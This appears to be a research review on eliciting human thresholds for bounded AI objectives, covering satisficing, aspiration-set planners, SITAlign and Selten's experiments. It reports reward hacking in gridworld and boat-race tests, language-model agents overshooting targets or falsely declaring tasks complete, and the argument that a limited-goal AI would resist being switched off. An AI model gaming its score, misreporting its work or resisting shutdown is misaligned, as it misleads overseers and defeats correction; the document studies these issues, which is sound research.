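# Eliciting acceptable outcome thresholds from people for bounded AI objectives

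## What a bounded objective is and why it needs thresholds from people

A bounded objective is a goal that an AI system fully meets once the outcomes of its actions fall within stated limits, so it gains nothing by going further. The usual alternative is a score that the system tries to maximize. Each limit is a threshold, the value on one dimension of an outcome at which the outcome becomes acceptable or unacceptable to someone. The task alone does not determine that value, so a person has to supply it. Economists, psychologists and health researchers have long studied how people arrive at such values, though almost never with AI in mind.

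Suppose a household robot looks after a dozen tomato plants. Its owner could give it a point every hour for each plant that looks watered and tell it to collect as many points as it can. Or the owner could ask it to keep the soil moist but not waterlogged, using at most 20 litres of water a day. The robot always has more to gain under the point score, but with the limits it may be finished by ten in the morning.

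### Why designers want limits

The tomato garden comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of miniature simulated worlds from 2017. In several of them, the score an agent sees can differ from a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In the garden, a bucket makes every plant look watered. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into a text version of the garden. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible score and 3.41 on the hidden one. Real watering can earn roughly 15 points and the visible score can reach roughly 55, so only the bucket can produce the highest visible scores. However, the prompts left out both the goal and the scoring rule, so some of GPT-5-mini's gap may be due to confusion.

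Çağatan and Zhao's training runs are better evidence. They trained smaller models directly on the visible score in a simulated boat race that awards points for each crossing of an arrow tile. The models learned to move back and forth over a single tile. For the two largest, the visible score settled at about 22 and the hidden score near zero, a gap that the untrained versions had not shown. Completing laps would have earned more points even on the visible score, but the models never tried it.

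A maximiser can exploit errors in its score, and the dangerous errors are those that give a bad output a high score. This is a version of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the whole problem to that law. Designers often say that a maximiser exploits every error, but that is too strong. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified kind of model that some errors do no harm. A wrong score on an output that the model almost never produces has almost no effect, and marking down a mediocre output can even speed up learning by keeping the model from settling there. The case for limits depends on designers not knowing where the dangerous errors are, since they would correct any they knew about.

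Limits remove the reward for going to extremes, but they do not fix a bad measure. If the owner asks for at least ten plants that look watered, the bucket still meets the request. SatisfIA, a research project that designs AI agents without a score to maximise, also argues that limits are usually easier to meet than a maximum, so the agent has several ways to succeed and its designer can have it choose among them based on safety. The project's example is a climate-managing system that must keep warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP.

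Many designs mix the two kinds of goal. In safe reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards under safety limits, the system usually maximises a score while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour below a threshold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that the safety goal will very probably conflict with the main goal, and that the AI may then find loopholes in the safety goal. A fully bounded objective avoids this conflict because it has no main score to maximise. But the system then has little besides the thresholds to guide it, so a badly chosen threshold does more damage.

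Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, call the region of acceptable outcomes an aspiration set. One of their examples is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most one euro apiece. With *o* oranges, *a* apples and a total cost of *c* euros, the set contains every outcome with *o*, *a* ≥ 0 and *c* ≤ *o* + *a* = 10. The agent does not weigh fruit against money, because whoever wrote the set already did so by choosing the number of pieces and the price limit.

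### Satisficing

The idea of settling for good enough is much older than AI safety. The economist Herbert Simon, who was also a founder of AI, called it satisficing, which means searching until an option meets your thresholds and then taking it. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea to Milwaukee in 1934–35, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the aims, but they kept quarrelling over whether to spend money on maintenance or play supervision. According to Simon's textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar bought in each. They couldn't, because nobody could measure it and because the public works administrator saw a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it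 as a place for children to play together with adults to guide them.

Simon's answer to how people decide anything in such conditions was that they form an aspiration level, a result they would be satisfied with, and accept the first option that reaches it. He took the notion from Kurt Lewin and other psychologists, whose work had shown that aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. The formal version appeared in a 1955 paper, which a competition-policy journal reprinted in 2010 with McSweeney's *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. In that model an outcome with several dimensions is satisfactory only if

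V<sub>i</sub> ≥ k<sub>i</sub> for every dimension i,

where V<sub>i</sub> is what the outcome delivers on dimension i and k<sub>i</sub> is the threshold there. A splendid salary cannot make up for an unbearable climate. Nothing guarantees that the thresholds are feasible, meaning that some available course of action meets them all. Simon relied partly on falling aspirations to get a stuck search moving again.

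AI designers have adopted satisficing for nearly the opposite reason. Simon's choosers stop early because they cannot compute the best option, whereas the worry about a capable AI system is that it will find the best option according to a score that is slightly wrong. The SatisfIA project distances itself from the term "satisficer", arguing that a satisficer still has a more-is-better function and merely stops partway up it. A person setting a threshold for a satisficer has to decide how far up a scale is enough, while a person doing so for SatisfIA's design has to decide where the acceptable region ends, possibly on both sides.

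### Kinds of threshold

Some thresholds are floors. British law lets packers of flour or rice use the minimum system, described in the government's guidance *Weights and measures*, under which a pack may hold more than the label says but never less. Others are ceilings. In an example from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an electric car on its way to a charging station must not use more energy than its battery holds. Soil moisture and the two-degree climate goal both need a range with a lower and an upper limit. A range is harder for people to specify, because they may be sure of one limit and have only a vague idea of the other.

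A threshold can also mark either the least a person would tolerate or the level that would satisfy them. In Simon's 1955 paper, a homeowner regards $15,000 as an acceptable price for a house. Simon explains that a psychologist would draw the line at the seller's aspiration level, and an economist at the price at which the seller is indifferent between selling and not selling. The same seller could easily aspire to $15,000 and be indifferent at $13,000. Asking "What would you be happy with?" elicits the higher number, and asking "What is the least you would take?" elicits the lower. A bounded objective makes no distinction among outcomes inside its limits, so if the owner gives the lower number, an AI system may deliver only that minimum every time.

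It also matters whether a limit applies to every single case, the average, or the probability of failure. Packers who do not use the minimum system must meet all three kinds of limit at once. For a bag labelled 500 g, the tolerance in *Weights and measures* is 15 g, and the rules are as follows.

- The bags in a batch must hold at least 500 g on average.
- Only a small share may hold less than 485 g. Pembrokeshire County Council's *Packaged goods* puts that share at no more than 2.5% in general.
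- No bag may hold less than 470 g.

Each rule excludes some batches that pass the other two. If half the bags hold 480 g and half hold 520 g, the average is fine and no bag is below 470 g, but far too many are under 485 g. A batch with 490 g in every bag breaks only the rule on the average. A batch with 999 bags of 501 g and one of 460 g breaks only the rule on single bags.

Safety limits in reinforcement learning vary in the same way. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways to write one, including a cap on the expected total cost, a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and a cap that must hold with certainty at every step. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who train humanoid robots and drones, stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limiting the chance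 of hitting an obstacle is not equivalent to limiting expected cost.

A hypothetical robot touches nothing in 99 runs out of 100, and in the other it scrapes along a wall and collides 50 times. Its chance of a collision in any run is 1%, but it averages 0.5 collisions per run. A 1% cap on the chance of a collision therefore guarantees very little about the average. A cap of 0.01 on the average guarantees at most a 1% chance of any collision, because the average can never be smaller than the chance.

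Dima and colleagues write their limits on expected totals. Taken literally, these limits let an agent fulfil the fruit order by bringing home twenty pieces half the time and nothing the other half, provided the cost limit also holds on average. Hardly anyone who asks for ten pieces of fruit means that. A designer can tighten such a goal by also limiting the spread. In a SatisfIA example, a spaceship's expected position after a week must be a given point, with a standard deviation of at most 100 km. But the designer has to know that the person wants the spread limited. A person who answers "ten", "two degrees" or "1%" therefore also needs to say whether the number applies to each case, to the average or to the odds.

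### What "reliable" can mean

Suppose the tomato owner has settled on a threshold of 20 litres a day. Asking whether it is reliable may mean asking whether she would give the same figure next month (stability) or whether the figure fits her other answers (consistency). An owner who allows 20 litres a day and 200 litres a week has contradicted herself, since seven days at 20 litres make 140. Validity is a separate property, which a threshold has if the owner accepts the outcomes it allows when she is faced with them.

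An answer can have one of these properties and lack another. The owner may say 20 litres every time, and multiply it correctly, only because the old water butt held 20 litres, when the plants may need 30. An owner who moves from 20 to 30 litres after a dry July has given an unstable answer, but the new one is quite possibly better. Lewin's rising and falling aspirations are a reason for caution, because a changed threshold may be noise or may reflect something the person has learned.

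Textbook economics takes stability and consistency for granted. Simon's 1955 paper describes its "economic man" as having a stable and well-organised system of preferences. The same paper gives a good reason to doubt that validity comes with them, since nobody knows how well they like cheese until they have eaten some. A designer should care most about validity, because the system will act on the threshold and people will live with the results. Validity is also the hardest of the three to check. Testing stability takes a second questionnaire, but a proper test of validity requires the person to experience the outcome, or at least be given a convincing description of it. A threshold fails this test if it lets through outcomes that the person rejects or excludes ones that the person would gladly have accepted.

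### Whose thresholds

For the tomatoes, it is enough to ask the owner. Dima and colleagues also have the user specify the aspiration, though they acknowledge that different stakeholders' preferences may be hard to combine. A delivery robot on a pavement puts passers-by at risk as well as its user, so there is a case for asking the people affected. With packaged flour, the law sets the 15 g tolerance, the packer or importer must meet the limits under *Duty to comply with the three packers' rules*, and the buyer bears any shortfall. Where an outcome affects nearly everyone, as the climate does, the natural source of thresholds may be the public.

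Experts are the other obvious candidates. They know more about what is feasible and what happens when a limit is crossed, but their training shapes what they notice. Simon recounted a study he did with a colleague named Dearborn in which executives read the same business case. Sales and accounting executives identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives identified a problem of internal organisation. Like the two Milwaukee managers, they might well have named limits on different things.

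The 1955 paper offers a simple way to combine such people's thresholds. Each dimension of the outcome stands for one member of the group, and the outcome is satisfactory only if it meets every member's threshold. Simon applied the same rule to one person with several values, and it has the same weakness in both cases, because there may be no available outcome that meets every threshold. If the public works department had insisted on one sum for maintenance and the school board on another for supervision, and the city had less than the total, no budget would have passed.

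We therefore need evidence on whether people can supply thresholds that are stable, consistent and valid enough for an AI system to act on, and on how a designer should combine thresholds when the people with a stake in the outcome name different ones.

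## How thresholds enter AI systems and what a wrong one does

A designer can build a system whose only goal is to meet thresholds, or can add thresholds to a system that still maximises something. The planner of Dima and colleagues takes the first approach, while SITAlign, a 2025 method for steering a language model while it generates text, takes the second. Both designs meet their thresholds only on average unless the designer takes extra steps.

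### A planner with nothing to maximise

The planner starts with a model of its task, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Dima and colleagues add several evaluation metrics to this model instead of the reward used in reinforcement learning. A metric is a running count of something relevant, such as oranges bought or euros spent, and the design does not assume that more of it is better. Each step changes the counts, and a metric's total is the sum of its changes over the whole task.

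The user then supplies the aspiration set, which for *d* metrics is a convex polytope, a region of *d*-dimensional space with flat sides and no dents. Any mixture of two acceptable outcomes is therefore also acceptable, so a single aspiration set cannot express some ordinary preferences. For example, someone might be happy with ten oranges or ten apples but dislike a mixed bowl, yet any set that contains both outcomes also contains five oranges and five apples.

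Before acting, the planner works backwards from the end of the task to find out what is feasible. For each state *s*, the feasibility set V(*s*) holds every expected future total that some course of action could achieve from there. For each action *a*, Q(*s*, *a*) holds the totals that remain achievable once the planner has committed to *a*. At the end of the task nothing more can change, so V contains only zero. One step earlier,

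Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · [ f(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + V(*s′*) ],

where P is the probability of landing in state *s′* and f is the change in the metrics on the way. V(*s*) then consists of every probabilistic mixture of the sets Q(*s*, *a*). The exact shapes can be complicated, so the planner works with a simpler shape inside each one, a triangle for two metrics or a tetrahedron for three. The corners are the results of *d* + 1 fixed reference policies, a policy being a rule for choosing actions.

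The planner then acts in a loop.

1. In state *s* it holds an aspiration set that lies inside V(*s*).
2. For each of a few candidate actions, it shifts a copy of that set towards Q(*s*, *a*) and shrinks the copy until it fits inside. The copy becomes that action's aspiration.
3. It finds probabilities for the candidates such that the mixture of their aspirations falls inside the set it started with, and draws one action.
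4. Once it sees which state follows, it shifts and shrinks the action's aspiration to fit the feasibility set there, and begins again.

The planner may choose one of the candidate actions from all those available by any method, including a safety rule. It uses the other candidates to balance that choice. If the freely chosen action tends towards too much fruit, the planner mixes in one that tends towards too little. Smaller aspiration sets allow more freedom in the next choice but leave a narrower range of acceptable behaviour for later.

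Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the aspiration feasible at every step, so the expected total for the whole task falls within the original set. The proof assumes that the model of the task is correct and finite, that the task never returns to an earlier state, and that the original set overlaps with what is feasible. The proof also covers goals with only a floor, such as "at least 50". A planner with such a goal starts as a satisficer, but the shrinking can put a ceiling on its later aspirations, so it avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does.

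### Ten pieces of fruit

In the fruit order, the condition *c* ≤ *o* + *a* = 10 limits the total cost to ten euros but not the price of each piece, so nine pieces at 90 cents and one at €1.90 would pass. If the household meant that no piece should cost more than a euro, the designer needs another metric that counts pieces above that price, with a limit of zero.

Suppose a household asks its robot for ten pieces of fruit for eight euros. The robot can walk to a market, where fruit costs 80 cents apiece and it can buy up to 20 pieces, so the order is easily feasible. Or it can try a corner stand with the same fruit, price and limit, but the stand is open only half the time, and by the time the robot finds it shut, the market has closed too. Because half the trips to the stand bring home nothing, the expected number of pieces there ranges from zero to ten, which makes ten just feasible. If the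 robot chooses the stand, the planner has to set an aspiration of 20 pieces if the stand is open and zero if it is shut. The expected total is ten pieces for eight euros, so the guarantee holds, but the household gets either nothing or twice what it ordered.

Averaging can also make an impossible order look feasible. If the market sold fruit only in nets of eight or twelve, and the robot could carry only one net, the robot could never bring home ten pieces. The planner would pick one of the two nets at random, with equal probability, and count the order as fulfilled because the average is ten.

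Dima and colleagues offer two remedies. The planner can favour actions that keep the variance of the total low. Buying 0 or 20 pieces with equal probability has a standard deviation of ten pieces, while buying ten at the market has none. But the planner then only prefers low variance among candidate actions and doesn't guarantee it. The stronger remedy is a metric that ends at 1 if a stated event happens and at 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of the event, so a limit on the average also limits that probability. If the event is "exactly ten pieces for at most ten euros" and the metric must average at least 0.95, the robot may try the stand on no more than one trip in ten. However, the household must then supply a probability as well as a quantity and a price.

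An order can also be infeasible. Suppose a bad harvest pushes the cheapest fruit to €1.20. Ten pieces now cost at least €12, and the aspiration set contains no feasible point. The planner would detect this before the robot sets out, because it begins choosing its reference policies by searching for such a point. This is better than finding out halfway through the task, but the guarantee does not cover what the robot should do next.

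If the robot falls back on the feasible outcome nearest to the order, the result depends on the units. If the designer measures money in euros, the nearest whole number of pieces is nine, for €10.80. In cents, the overspend counts as 80 instead of 0.8, and the nearest is eight pieces, for €9.60. Any such fallback still has to weigh fruit against money, so it would be safer for the robot to ask again.

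A system that learns by trial and error cannot check feasibility in advance. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of paying off. It scores each option by

(share of past trials) × (average payoff so far − target)

and takes the option with the highest score. Once some option beats the target, the formula favours options the learner has already tried often, so it settles down. If every option falls short, all the scores are negative and the least-tried options look best, so the learner never stops exploring. Take two options that pay off 80% and 20% of the time, and a target of 100%. The scores balance when the learner gives one trial in five to the worse option, and it goes on doing so indefinitely.

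In simulations with eight options and the same unreachable target, the payoff lost by not choosing the best option grew linearly. A version that lowered its target as evidence came in lost less. Simon also relied on lowering the target, but doing this with a safety limit is dangerous because the system would relax the limit just when the limit constrained it.

Thresholds that are too loose are harder to notice, because the system reports success. With a target of 10%, Shinriki and colleagues' learner can settle on the 20% option and never find the better one. The household's order lets the robot pay a euro for every piece of fruit even if fruit costs 20 cents. The order also leaves out ripeness, and an unmentioned dimension in effect has the loosest possible threshold. Designers have some reason to like loose thresholds, because they leave more room for safety criteria, but the person who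 lives with the outcome may well want a tight one.

### A language model with thresholds

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which introduces SITAlign, presents satisficing as maximising the most important objective while keeping the others acceptable. Simon's 1955 rule did not maximise anything, but this version fits a common wish that language models be as helpful as possible while being harmless enough.

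A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Let *s* be the prompt plus the text so far and *z* a possible next token. Reward models, which are programs trained to score text for a quality such as helpfulness, supply the scores. Q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *z*) is the score that the finished response can expect from reward model *i* if *z* comes next. At each token, SITAlign looks for the probabilities π that

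maximise E[Q<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *z*)] − β<sub>1</sub> · D(π, π<sub>0</sub>)

subject to E[Q<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *z*)] ≥ β<sub>i</sub> for *i* = 2, …, N.

Here E is the average over possible next tokens, π<sub>0</sub> stands for the original model's probabilities, and D measures how far π departs from them. The thresholds are β<sub>2</sub> to β<sub>N</sub>, while β<sub>1</sub> sets the price of departing from the original model. The solution has the form

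π(*z*) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(*z*) · exp[ (Q<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>Q<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>N</sub>Q<sub>N</sub>) / β<sub>1</sub> ].

Each multiplier λ<sub>i</sub> is the weight that dimension *i* needs to meet its threshold. If the response would meet the threshold anyway, the multiplier is zero and that dimension has no influence. Otherwise it rises until the expected score just reaches β<sub>i</sub>. SITAlign recomputes these weights from the thresholds at every token, whereas in an ordinary weighted sum the designer picks them.

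In a made-up case, the original model is equally likely to begin its reply to a dubious request by complying or by declining. Complying has an expected helpfulness of 2 and an expected harmlessness of −20, while declining has 0 and −4. With β<sub>1</sub> = 1 and no threshold, the system complies 88% of the time, for an average harmlessness of about −18. A threshold of −12 requires a multiplier of 1/8, which makes the two openings equally likely and brings the average to exactly −12. The system then meets the threshold even though half of its replies begin by complying, with an expected harmlessness of −20.

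SITAlign applies the threshold again at the next token, so it may recover from a bad opening. But a text can reach a point from which no continuation scores well enough. The exact multiplier would then grow without limit. SITAlign's approximate formula, used to save time, still returns a finite multiplier, so the model keeps writing without any signal that the threshold can't be met. Dima and colleagues' planner, by contrast, detects an infeasible goal before it starts.

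In the tests, GPT-4 compared SITAlign's responses with those of a baseline model. On a set of safety-related prompts, SITAlign did 22.3% better on helpfulness than a method that maximises a weighted sum of the scores, but worse on harmlessness. A threshold should have this effect, since it gives up harmlessness above the required level to gain helpfulness. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the threshold is in the right place. SITAlign still maximises helpfulness, so it can still exploit errors in that score. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether the approach reduces that problem.

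### Where the number −12 came from

SITAlign's designers used the threshold of −12 for harmlessness, and they wrote that choosing a threshold is "not particularly challenging in practice for a given reward model". They had an open language model, Zephyr-7B, respond to prompts from the safety dataset and scored the responses with a reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0. They sorted the responses into six equal score ranges, with 20 responses in each, and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless.

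This is a sensible way to find out what a score means, but a poor way to find out what people accept, because nobody asked them. The designers say that human feedback could refine the threshold, but GPT-4 both set the threshold and judged the results, so the tests could not show whether GPT-4's standards differ from anyone else's.

The harmlessness threshold of −12 also applies to only one reward model. In the experiment on humour, which used a different reward model, the corresponding threshold was −0.5. A designer who replaces the reward model has to set a new threshold, and a user can't tell from −12 what the system will do. A person could judge the 90% figure instead, which implies that up to one response in ten may be harmful. Many people would consider that far too many for some kinds of request but would not mind it for others. The designers did not justify the 90%. For the main comparison,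 they described the same −12 as requiring the response to do at least as well as the baseline model's in half of the comparisons. A response can meet that criterion and still be unacceptable if the baseline's response was worse.

SITAlign also applies the threshold differently from how the designers found it. The 90% refers to individual responses that each scored −12 or more, but SITAlign keeps the *average* at −12, which allows many responses below it. The original responses also came from a model that was not optimized to score near the threshold. A system that gives up harmlessness for helpfulness wherever it can will tend to produce responses near −12, and those may well be harmful more often than the original responses that scored above it.

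The claim is right about a narrow task. Given a reward model, a judge and a required success rate, finding the matching score is easy. The hard part is deciding whom to ask and finding out what success rate they would accept.

### Objections to settling for enough

Even with sound thresholds, a bounded objective may not make a system safe. Some of the strongest critics of bounded objectives share the designers' worry about maximisers, but point out that a limited goal can still bring a system into conflict with people. A system with the goal of making only a few trillion paperclips has reason to stop anyone who might switch it off before it finishes.

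Jobst Heitzig, one of the planner's four designers, agrees that conflicting goals are a serious problem and does not claim that aspirations solve AI safety by themselves. Heitzig sees the conflict as ultimately between people, because a person gave the system its task, and concludes that a well-designed system should refuse tasks that interfere with what others foreseeably want. For the most powerful systems, Heitzig suggests that a human jury approve the plans, and expects it to reject almost any maximising goal. This is reasonable, but the jury would need its own thresholds for how much interference is too much, and its members may disagree about them.

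Critics also doubt that unsafe ways of meeting a goal are rare. If one adequate plan in a thousand does serious harm, a system that picks adequate plans at random and carries out ten thousand tasks will do serious harm about ten times. Dima and colleagues say that random choice among adequate actions can itself be a useful safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. But Heitzig, replying to critics, concedes that unsafe plans may not be rare enough, and gives this as the reason for choosing among adequate plans by explicit safety criteria.

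One criterion in the paper measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given state if it tried, or if it broke down. Another measures how far its behaviour departs from a default policy, perhaps one learned from watching people. To combine several criteria, Dima and colleagues propose choosing an action with a probability proportional to

exp( −β · Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> g<sub>j</sub>(*a*) ),

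where g<sub>j</sub>(*a*) is the action's score on criterion *j*, α<sub>j</sub> is the weight of that criterion, and β controls how strongly the scores count. Somebody has to choose those weights. The aspiration set keeps trade-offs between metrics out of the goal, but similar trade-offs come back when the planner chooses how to meet it.

The researcher Alex Turner has argued that satisficers tend to seek power much as maximisers do. Heitzig answers that the argument seems to assume an agent that picks at random from a set of policies, which the planner need not do. If so, whether the planner seeks power depends on its safety criteria, which are heuristics. The proof covers the aspiration set but not how much power the agent gains on the way.

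### Whether language models stop at a target

The planner meets its aspirations because its designers built it to. A language model given a target in its instructions has no such mechanism, so researchers have to test whether it stops at the target.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) had two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, keep a quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume and saw the result. Both models largely succeeded with one quantity, but with two independent quantities, both repeatedly drove one of them far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved correctly for about 40 steps, then began pushing up the second quantity and finished 227 units above a target of 100. In another, it kept increasing its consumption, usually by five units at a time, and finished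 10,978 units above target. When a quantity was too high, the model only had to wait, which both models had managed with a single quantity.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) also reports that a model usually does not recover once this behaviour starts. Possible explanations include a tendency to copy its own recent actions and a habit of maximising left over from training, but the experiments do not distinguish between them. The paper gives no overall failure rate, and both models it tested are far behind current ones. The runs show that a model can understand a range and stay within it for dozens of steps before failing, so passing a short test is weak evidence that a model will keep complying.

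A gambling experiment fits less well with the idea that targets restrain a system. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six small or older models, which chose between stopping and three gambles that all lost money on average. When the prompt included a request for the model to set its own target balance and stopping point, about 36% of games ended in bankruptcy, against about 19% without the request. An instruction to maximise the final balance made no such difference. Models that set a target also raised it during play in nearly half the games. If only goals the model stated outright are counted, the share was 25% to 37%, depending on the prompt.

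Part of the explanation may be that the targets were infeasible. In a losing game, no strategy has an expected balance above the starting one. A model that aims higher can get there only by luck, and its chances are best with the gamble whose outcomes vary most. The models chose that gamble in 38% to 42% of cases with a target and 26% to 32% without one. Animals similarly tend to prefer variable food sources when their expected intake falls below what they need, as Shinriki and colleagues note. An infeasible target can thus make a system take larger risks as well as keep acting. However, the models in this experiment chose their own targets and could change them, so the results don't show how they would treat a target that a person had fixed.

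Newer agents often make the opposite mistake and stop too soon. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long cases in which they must reach a set of required outcomes on a patient's behalf. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. All 87 incomplete runs by Gemini 3.7 Flash ended before that limit. The agents also often reported that a case was complete when it was not. When a threshold sets a floor, stopping too soon matters as much as overshooting, because an agent that wrongly judges the floor met will stop as readily as one that has met it.

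Better instructions may not fix this. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents that searched for answers in sources that sometimes kept failing. When the researchers told the agents how many actions they had, they tended to use them all. Raising the budget from eight actions to sixteen delayed their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled their queries to a failing source, but they didn't succeed more often. When the researchers allowed answers without evidence, one model, Qwen3-8B, stopped earlier, but often before it had received any real result, even when the source would have recovered. No model given a stopping rule in words did as well as agents whose stopping rule the researchers enforced.

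The models in that last experiment were mostly small, and stronger ones may follow a stated rule better. For now, a designer who needs a limit to hold has good reason to build it into a program around the model. That program will apply the number exactly, even when a household that ordered ten pieces of fruit would much rather have nine than none.

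## Aspiration levels in theory and in the laboratory

When a robot reports that it can't carry out an order, the person who gave it has to lower a threshold. Aspiration adaptation theory describes how someone with several goals might decide which threshold to lower and by how much. Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten published the theory in 1962, and Selten set it out again in 1998. Since then, experimenters have asked people for their aspirations in simulated markets, investments and searches, and have checked whether their choices match those aspirations.

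### Raising and lowering aspirations

The theory is about people who have no common measure for their goals. Each goal has a goal variable, such as profit or market share, with a scale of possible aspiration levels. The person doesn't know in advance which combinations of levels are feasible, but can check any one of them, much as a manager can ask a department whether it could reach a sales figure. In a lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Selten explained the procedure with roughly the following example.

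1. Start with a combination of aspiration levels, perhaps the one from last year, and check whether it is feasible.
2. If it is feasible, raise the most urgent goal variable by one step. If that turns out to be too much, go back and try the next most urgent.
3. If the starting combination is infeasible, lower one goal variable, called the retreat variable, step by step until the combination is feasible. Then try raising again.
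4. Stop when the combination is feasible and no single level can go any higher. Carry out the plan that achieves it.

Suppose a baker cares about her weekly profit and how many customers she serves. Lower prices bring in more customers but less profit. The table shows the highest profit she could make at each number of customers, before and after her rent goes up by €200 a week. She has never seen these figures and can only ask her accountant about one combination at a time.

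| Customers a week | Highest profit before the rise | Highest profit after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | €900 | €700 |
| 250 | €800 | €600 |
| 300 | €700 | €500 |
| 350 | €400 | €200 |

She starts at 250 customers and a profit of €500, and moves in steps of 50 customers or €100. If customers are more urgent to her, she asks about raising that goal first and learns that 300 is feasible but 350 is not. She then raises the profit goal to €600 and then to €700. She can't raise either goal further, so she stops at 300 customers and €700. If profit had been more urgent, she would have stopped at 250 customers and €800.

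Then the rent goes up, and she can no longer have both 300 customers and a profit of €700. If profit is her retreat variable, she keeps the 300 customers and accepts a profit of €500. If she gives way on customers, she keeps the €700 and accepts 200 customers.

The baker never has to say what a customer is worth in euros or compare the points where she might have stopped. Her order of urgency and her retreat variable still determine the trade-off between customers and money, so anyone who used this procedure to collect thresholds would need to ask about both.

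Selten argues against a single utility function on the grounds that people could not keep one consistent. Checking a body of preferences or probability judgements for consistency is an NP-complete problem, so in practice the work can grow very rapidly with the number of judgements. The argument is a good one for a large company's planning but weaker for a baker with two goals, who could probably put a price on a customer if she had to.

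A planner like that of Dima and colleagues could replace the accountant, since it can check whether a combination of thresholds is feasible. However, the procedure keeps raising the levels until no further increase is feasible. If the baker gave a system floors of 300 customers and €700, the system would have hardly any plans left to choose from, and so little room to pick a safe one. A designer who borrows the procedure would do better to stop it a few steps early.

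### A monopoly and a bank

For a long time Selten could not test the theory properly, because a test needs a task in which people have several goals and can state them. *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited* (Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch, 2012) provided such a task, a simulated monopoly. Each of 63 participants ran the firm for 50 periods and tried to earn as much as possible in total. They knew which variables influenced which and where there were delays, but not how strong the effects were. In every period they chose goal variables from a list, such as profit, product quality, brand awareness and unit cost, and set an aspiration level for each one chosen. The software then showed them whether the combination was feasible and whether it left room for improvement.

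According to Selten's lecture, 92% of the sets of goals that participants settled on had more than one variable. The more successful participants tended to choose goals that let them control profit, quality and brand awareness together. A profit target alone can lead a firm to neglect quality, which makes more money this period but loses customers later. The best participant kept all three variables under control in every period and earned over 94% of the highest possible profit. This suggests that designers of bounded objectives should ask people which variables to limit as carefully as they ask where to set the limits.

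Selten (2008), in *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, also found that participants with at least median success changed their goal variables less often than the others. Many participants' aspirations eventually stayed nearly constant for several periods, and these participants tended to do better than those whose aspirations never stabilized. This does not necessarily mean that keeping the same goals improves results, since someone who has understood the market has little reason to change them. Some participants whose aspirations had stabilized also deliberately broke the theory's rules to look for a more profitable stable point.

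Selten's *Experimente über dynamische Investitionsentscheidungen in einer stochastischen Umgebung* describes a later experiment, with a control group, in which 136 economics students each ran a financial institution for up to 60 periods and invested in a safer and a riskier kind of project. About 14% of the riskier projects defaulted in normal periods and about 61% in a crisis. The students knew that a crisis was very likely, but not how bad it would be. Half of them entered the balance sheet figures directly. The other half chose goal variables and set aspiration levels for them. One of the available variables was the highest default rate the institution could survive. To set a level for it, a student only had to decide which disasters to prepare for, without estimating how likely they were.

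The theory makes three predictions about such students. If their aspirations are feasible and leave room for improvement, they will raise exactly one. If their aspirations are infeasible, they will lower exactly one. If there is nothing left to improve, they will go on to the next period. These predictions were right 80%, 77% and 86% of the time. A prediction that allows almost any move would be right most of the time, so Selten subtracted the share of possible moves each prediction allowed (13%, 13% and 6%). The resulting scores were still good, at about 67, 64 and 80 percentage points. People who can check feasibility seem to adjust one threshold at a time.

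The comparison between the two groups matters more for AI. As quiet periods went by, the loss students could expect in a crisis grew among those who entered figures directly but stayed roughly level among those who set aspirations. Selten explains this by arguing that a quiet period contains no information about crises, and that people notice this when they have to set a goal for surviving one. If he is right, stating a limit helps protect people against complacency.

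The results at the end were less clear, though. Of the students who set aspirations, 51% went bankrupt, compared with 44% of the others, a difference that may well be due to chance. Among the students who stayed solvent, those with aspirations earned more. But that comparison leaves out the bankrupt students, about half of each group, and setting aspirations could produce the same result by making some students rich and others bankrupt.

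### Paying people for their aspirations

In Selten's experiments, people earned money from profits, and their aspirations were only a means to that end. Other experimenters pay for the aspirations themselves. Typically, participants receive the amount they aspired to if their choice achieves it, and less or nothing if it doesn't. This gives them a reason to state the highest level they expect to reach. It also seems to affect the results, since Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009) note in *Satisficing in sales competition* that earlier studies had found only weak support for satisficing without such payments.

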